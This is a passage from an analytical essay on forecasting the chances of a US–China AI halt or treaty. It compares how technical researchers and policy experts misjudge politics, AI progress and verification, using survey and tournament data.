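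The article lists disputes that a one-page agreement would have to settle. Four days before Altman spoke, American security agencies had accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American models. Chinese state media called Amodei's proposed slowdown a ploy to hold China back. Beijing also wants an equal say in what counts as a threat, and it won't accept rules that American companies are free to ignore. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University, doubted that the two governments would get beyond a statement of principles without "some accident or crisis".

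Altman may have had such a statement in mind, and one page is enough for that. The length of an arms-control agreement depends mostly on how much the parties need to check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which needed no inspectors, has five short articles. New START, which only limited numbers of weapons, has a main text of 17 pages and a protocol of about 165, much of it on inspections and notifications. MIRI's draft has fifteen articles and, by MIRI's count, more than fifty pages with appendices, and it still leaves many technical details for later.

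*The Economist* had predicted that the two sides might only issue parallel statements. The September summit went somewhat further, producing a dialogue and an incident channel, but this was far less than the deal Altman had in mind. Altman is an executive, not a researcher, and his company benefits if people think an agreement is within easy reach, so his remark is poor evidence of how well researchers judge politics.

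Technical people who want a halt can be too optimistic even when their forecasts are conditional. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it is an open question whether world leaders will come to believe the facts about AI, but that if they do, stopping is not unrealistic. MIRI's 2024 strategy similarly assumes that policymakers will pass strong enough laws if and only if they understand that superintelligence would kill everyone. This treats politics mainly as a problem of information. But in Grace's game, two governments that both put the danger at 50% will still race if each expects the other to, just as Washington and Moscow raced after the Cuban missile crisis.

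MIRI has also collected statements in which Chinese officials and prominent figures show willingness to work with others on governing AI. It updated the collection in October 2026 and dates the earliest signals to 2017. The statements are reasonable evidence that Beijing would talk. But a government can favour global governance and still reject a halt, as Xi does when he calls for spreading AI to poorer countries.

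### Why clever people might misread politics

One reason may be that people can badly underestimate public support for a policy. In a 2022 study, Gregg Sparkman and colleagues asked 6,119 Americans what share of the country supported major climate policies, such as a carbon tax. Actual support was between 66% and 80%, depending on the policy, but the average guess was between 37% and 43%. Americans in every state and demographic group the researchers examined guessed too low. If people underestimate support for limits on AI as badly, they will mistake a majority view for a fringe one, as Byrnes seems to have done.

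The parallel is imperfect, because people who opposed the climate policies underestimated support for them the most. Researchers who fear AI presumably favour limits on it, so this effect should make them underestimate support for those limits less than other people do.

Politicians misjudge voters as well. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron used surveys from 2012 and 2014 in which 3,765 politicians estimated opinion in their districts on nine issues. Politicians from both parties, especially Republicans, thought their constituents were much more conservative than they actually were. The researchers suspect this happened because conservatives contacted politicians more often. AI companies have lobbyists and most voters worried about AI don't, so legislators may likewise hear too little about public demand for limits.

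If legislators underestimate public support for a law, they will vote as if that support did not exist, so a researcher can be wrong about voters and still right about Congress. This would help explain why federal law changed so little after 2022 while public alarm grew so much. A well-publicised poll or election result might then move Congress even if no voters changed their minds.

A second line of research concerns overconfidence. In experiments published in 2015, Stavroula Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how well they knew various terms, some of them invented, such as "annualized credit". People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented financial terms, even after the researchers accounted for their actual knowledge. In another experiment, the researchers made some participants feel knowledgeable about geography, who then claimed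 to know more places that don't exist.

In the experiments, people who thought they knew biology overclaimed mainly in biology. This does not show that expertise in one field breeds false confidence in others, as some people think. The results apply to a researcher who has read a few histories of the Manhattan Project and now feels knowledgeable about arms control, not to a programmer who knows that she knows little about treaties.

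The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne comes closer to the problem with his idea of *epistemic trespassing*, in which an expert in one field judges questions in another without the necessary evidence or skills. Trespassers often don't notice, because recognising good work in a field takes some of the same skills as doing it. Ballantyne adds that many questions belong to several fields at once. The probability of a halt is one such question. Yudkowsky was within his expertise when he said that better algorithms would let more and more groups build dangerous AI. He and Altman were both trespassing when they judged how governments would respond. As a remedy, Ballantyne favours collaboration between people from the different fields.

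Forecasting outside their field can't be the whole explanation for why technical researchers expect no treaty. The specialists Tetlock studied forecast politics no better in their own fields than in others, and the arms-control negotiators whom Gladstone interviewed also expect no treaty.

None of these studies sampled AI researchers, so we can only guess whether they make the same errors. A cheap way to test this would be to ask a few hundred of them what share of American voters supports the Sanders and Casar bill and how many senators would back a weaker one, then compare their answers with polls and votes. Asking a similar number of political scientists the same questions would show whether the errors come from technical training or are common to everybody.

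### The better-supported error

The evidence that technical researchers are too pessimistic about politics is stronger than the evidence that they are too optimistic. Several people made pessimistic predictions in writing before 2023, events have contradicted some of those predictions, and MIRI has acknowledged that it was surprised. The evidence for excessive optimism consists mainly of a remark one executive made less than three months ago and a theory about what leaders would do if they were convinced.

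However, the pessimists have been proven wrong only about whether people would listen. Suppose that in 2022 a researcher gave AI risk a 10% chance of becoming a mainstream political issue, and a lasting halt a 2% chance if it did. Ignoring other routes to a halt, her estimate was 0.2%. The issue has since become mainstream, so if nothing else has changed, her estimate should now be 2%, which is ten times higher but still very low. To go much higher, she would need reasons to think that an American president would back a halt, that China would agree, and that inspectors could check it. The record since 2022 has given her little reason to think she was too pessimistic about those steps.

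## Do policy experts misjudge the technology?

A diplomat who expects no AI treaty is making a technical forecast as well as a political one. Her forecast depends on assumptions about how fast AI will improve, how dangerous it will look to governments, and whether inspectors could tell that a rival had stopped. If she is wrong about any of these, she should change her estimate of the probability of a halt, even if she understands the politics in Washington and Beijing perfectly.

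### The technical assumptions in a political forecast

Some policy analysts state their assumptions openly. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from a free-market think tank in Washington, supports talks with Beijing but advises against signing anything, because nobody could verify limits on AI. It argues that AI has no equivalent of the battleship tonnage that the Washington Naval Treaty limited in 1922, since counting a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) reveals little about what it can do, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it.

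This is partly right, because research on better algorithms is easy to hide. But MIRI's draft counts chips and computation, not parameters. Computing power is a rough counterpart to tonnage, though a given amount yields more capability as algorithms improve. The naval treaty is also an odd example, because battleships are hard to hide. That treaty system collapsed after Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving, which suggests that a halt might not last either.

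Suppose a specialist shares these doubts about verification and uses the earlier chain to estimate the chance of a halt that begins by 2035 and lasts five years. She bases the chance of a warning shot on Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2035. Together these imply about a 31% chance by 2035. For the other steps she uses the earlier figures, including the lower verification figures that reflect Jeremie Harris's doubts, and gets a 0.9% chance of such a halt.

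The table shows what happens if she changes her technical assumptions one after another. Each row keeps the changes above it.

| Assumption | Old value | New value | Chance of a lasting halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | – | – | 0.9% |
| A warning shot comes by 2035 | 31% | 60% | 1.5% |
| It frightens both governments | 25% | 50% | 2.7% |
| Verification works (frightened / not frightened) | 30% / 15% | 80% / 40% | 7.2% |

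Her estimate rises nearly eightfold, with verification making the largest difference, although she has not changed her mind about how a frightened or an unfrightened government would behave.

Faster progress also leaves governments less time. If it halved the chance that they could finish an agreement before superintelligence arrived, the 7.2% would fall to 3.6%. A specialist who changed only her view of the pace would end at 0.7%, lower than her original estimate. Convincing diplomats that AI is moving quickly is therefore not enough to raise their estimates of the chance of a halt, and could reasonably lower them.

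Some political forecasts barely depend on the technology. The Center for American Progress quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Evidence about AI would change that judgment only if it changed Beijing's behaviour.

### Who forecasts AI well?

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which used reciprocal scoring, ran from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and the rest were specialists, including about 30 in AI. They forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that participants could win prizes for good written reasons as well as for accuracy.

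By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, including four about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
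| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists and the superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, they would favour the specialists' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But the same surge in language models produced all four, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence, which favours the specialists by perhaps between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

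Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the specialists by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. In these cases specialists expected faster progress in their own field than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen.

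Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend, so a diplomat with no opinion about AI could reasonably assume that recent progress will continue.

We can't tell from this record who is right about the danger, because the correlations between accuracy on the short-range questions and views of the long-run risks were all close to zero. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI, or human-level AI, would exist by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' from 2% to 6%. The specialists' figure was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Most of the gap therefore concerned what advanced AI would do rather than how soon it would arrive.

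### A panel that keeps falling behind

Since June 2025 the institute has also surveyed a standing panel about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as top-cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and influential policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

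In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score any model would reach on a test of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. One reader replied that the score came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The jump was real, but solving one or two problems more or fewer would have changed the percentage a great deal.

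A second example is harder to dismiss. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimates the longest software task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by the hours a human expert would need. In April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

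Experts have changed their views only a little in response. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale, rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. Superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

Most people on the panel are not policy experts. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 97 of the 277 experts in a 2025 survey of the panel were research staff at policy think tanks. These researchers follow AI closely, so their forecasts may differ from a career diplomat's.

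### What officials and foreign-policy specialists think

The best survey of officials found that they generally expect advanced AI soon. Between April and July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, questioned 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a median forecast of 2032 for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field. The median respondent expected AI that far surpasses people about five years later, though 20 respondents thought this would never happen.

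The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. Differences in definition may explain much of the 18-year gap. The panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of valuable tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. Most of the panel also has to agree that it exists. Even so, nothing in the practitioners' answers suggests that they expect slower progress than the technical experts do.

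They also take the danger seriously. Their median probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. About a quarter (26%) gave at least a 10% chance that AI would kill more than ten million people by 2050. These answers are hard to compare with the 12% chance that the 2022 specialists gave to an AI catastrophe by 2100, because that figure covers only catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity.

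In their written comments, the practitioners were much more critical of their colleagues. Almost all of them agreed that the national security sector underestimates the pace of AI. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others thought the sector expects too much of present systems in some areas and too little in others.

The sample probably makes policy experts as a whole look better at judging AI than they are. The institute recruited through its own networks, and 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter, supported the survey. Officials who never think about AI would probably give later dates, or none. The comments about complacent colleagues also suggest this, although people in any profession tend to think their colleagues are behind.

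A second survey, by the Council on Foreign Relations, collected 362 responses in spring 2026 from people who know less about AI. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report that 73% of respondents rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, but only 39% said the same of technical developments in AI. Respondents were not asked when AGI would arrive, but they did estimate how many actors will be able to build frontier AI in 2035. This matters for a halt because two governments can more easily stop a few companies than dozens of developers around the world. 46% expected a few actors and 54% expected dozens, with few in between.

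That split probably reflects a disagreement about the technology. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, attribute it to one group expecting ever larger and costlier models to stay ahead, and the other expecting breakthroughs to make frontier AI small and cheap. Answers also varied with age, with 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expecting a few actors, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over, the largest age group. Nobody knows yet which group is right, but an error here would carry over into a forecast of whether a halt could work.

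There seems to be no comparable survey of members of Congress or Chinese officials, whose beliefs would matter more than those of retired practitioners.

### Why the policy experts may be right

Technical people have often expected too much too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Radiologists are still in demand. A diplomat who remembers such predictions has reason to discount the next one, though the forecasting errors measured since 2022 have mostly been underestimates of progress.

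It is also not yet clear whose current predictions are right. Murphy and colleagues report that leaders of frontier companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and that most of the study's panel disagrees. These leaders see unreleased models, but their forecasts also help them raise money. A practitioner in the national security survey complained that companies define AGI to "create hype for investment".

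Policy experts may also better understand how slowly institutions adopt a technology. One practitioner thought that military leaders overestimate what AI can do in the near term and underestimate how hard it is to fit into equipment. That could be true even if models keep improving at their present rate. Slow adoption matters less for a halt, because the systems campaigners fear most could cause harm from inside a company's data centre before any army has adopted them.

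Pessimism about verification has some technical support. Harris trained as a physicist, and even MIRI, which wants a halt, has not worked out all the details of inspection. So a diplomat's doubt that inspectors could find a hidden training run does not simply reflect ignorance of the engineering. But the diplomat could still be wrong about what engineers could build in five years with enough money, and nobody appears to have asked a large group of engineers about this.

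A policy expert also can't simply defer to technical experts on alignment, because they disagree so widely that the answer she got would depend mostly on whom she asked. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, considers it close to zero. Murphy and colleagues calculated that, on the panel's questions about the size of future changes, disagreement between forecasters accounts for 51% of the total variation and each forecaster's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

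### Comparing the errors

The table sets these findings beside the evidence on technical researchers' political judgments.

| Who misjudged what | Direction | Size | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers on public opinion | Too pessimistic | Large: they took a majority view for a fringe one | Fair: written predictions, but by a few people |
| Technical researchers on laws and treaties | Unclear | Small so far | Weak: only four years have passed |
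| Policy experts on the pace of AI | Probably too slow | On a mixed panel, a model reached the median forecast for 2030 about five years early | Fair for think-tank staff, weak for officials |
| Policy experts on the danger of AI | Unknown | Unknown | None: the forecasts have not resolved |
| Policy experts on verification | Unknown | Unknown | None: no government has tried it on AI |

AI specialists and superforecasters made the same error about pace as policy experts. Correcting it changes the odds of a halt only modestly. In the worked revision, the correction raised the estimate by a factor of 1.6 at most, whereas the researcher in the earlier example multiplied hers by ten after learning that the public would listen. Errors about danger and verification could matter most, but nobody has measured them.

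### What mixed panels have found

When technical and policy experts answer the same questions about AI, they mostly agree. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy professionals in the panel's first three surveys. An earlier survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023), asked people from AI companies, universities and civil society which safety practices companies should adopt. Company staff agreed with the proposals slightly more on average, but the groups did not differ significantly on any one proposal. Only about 50 people answered, so the survey could have missed differences. All of them had also already chosen to work on AI.

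Combining everyone's forecasts improves accuracy more than choosing the best group. In the 2022 tournament, the most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, while the median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual forecast. But a median can't correct an error that everyone shares, such as expecting AI to improve too slowly, and mixed teams like those at the 2023 workshop can share such errors too.

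The institute's panel may also have underestimated how quickly governments would act. In the survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. Those who expected a late date argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not meet the survey's criteria because Anthropic had already released both models. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration also got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. It also describes a secret licensing system for frontier models, which officials built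 within a few months despite their dislike of regulation. The institute said it would check whether the government's handling of GPT-5.6 meets its criteria.
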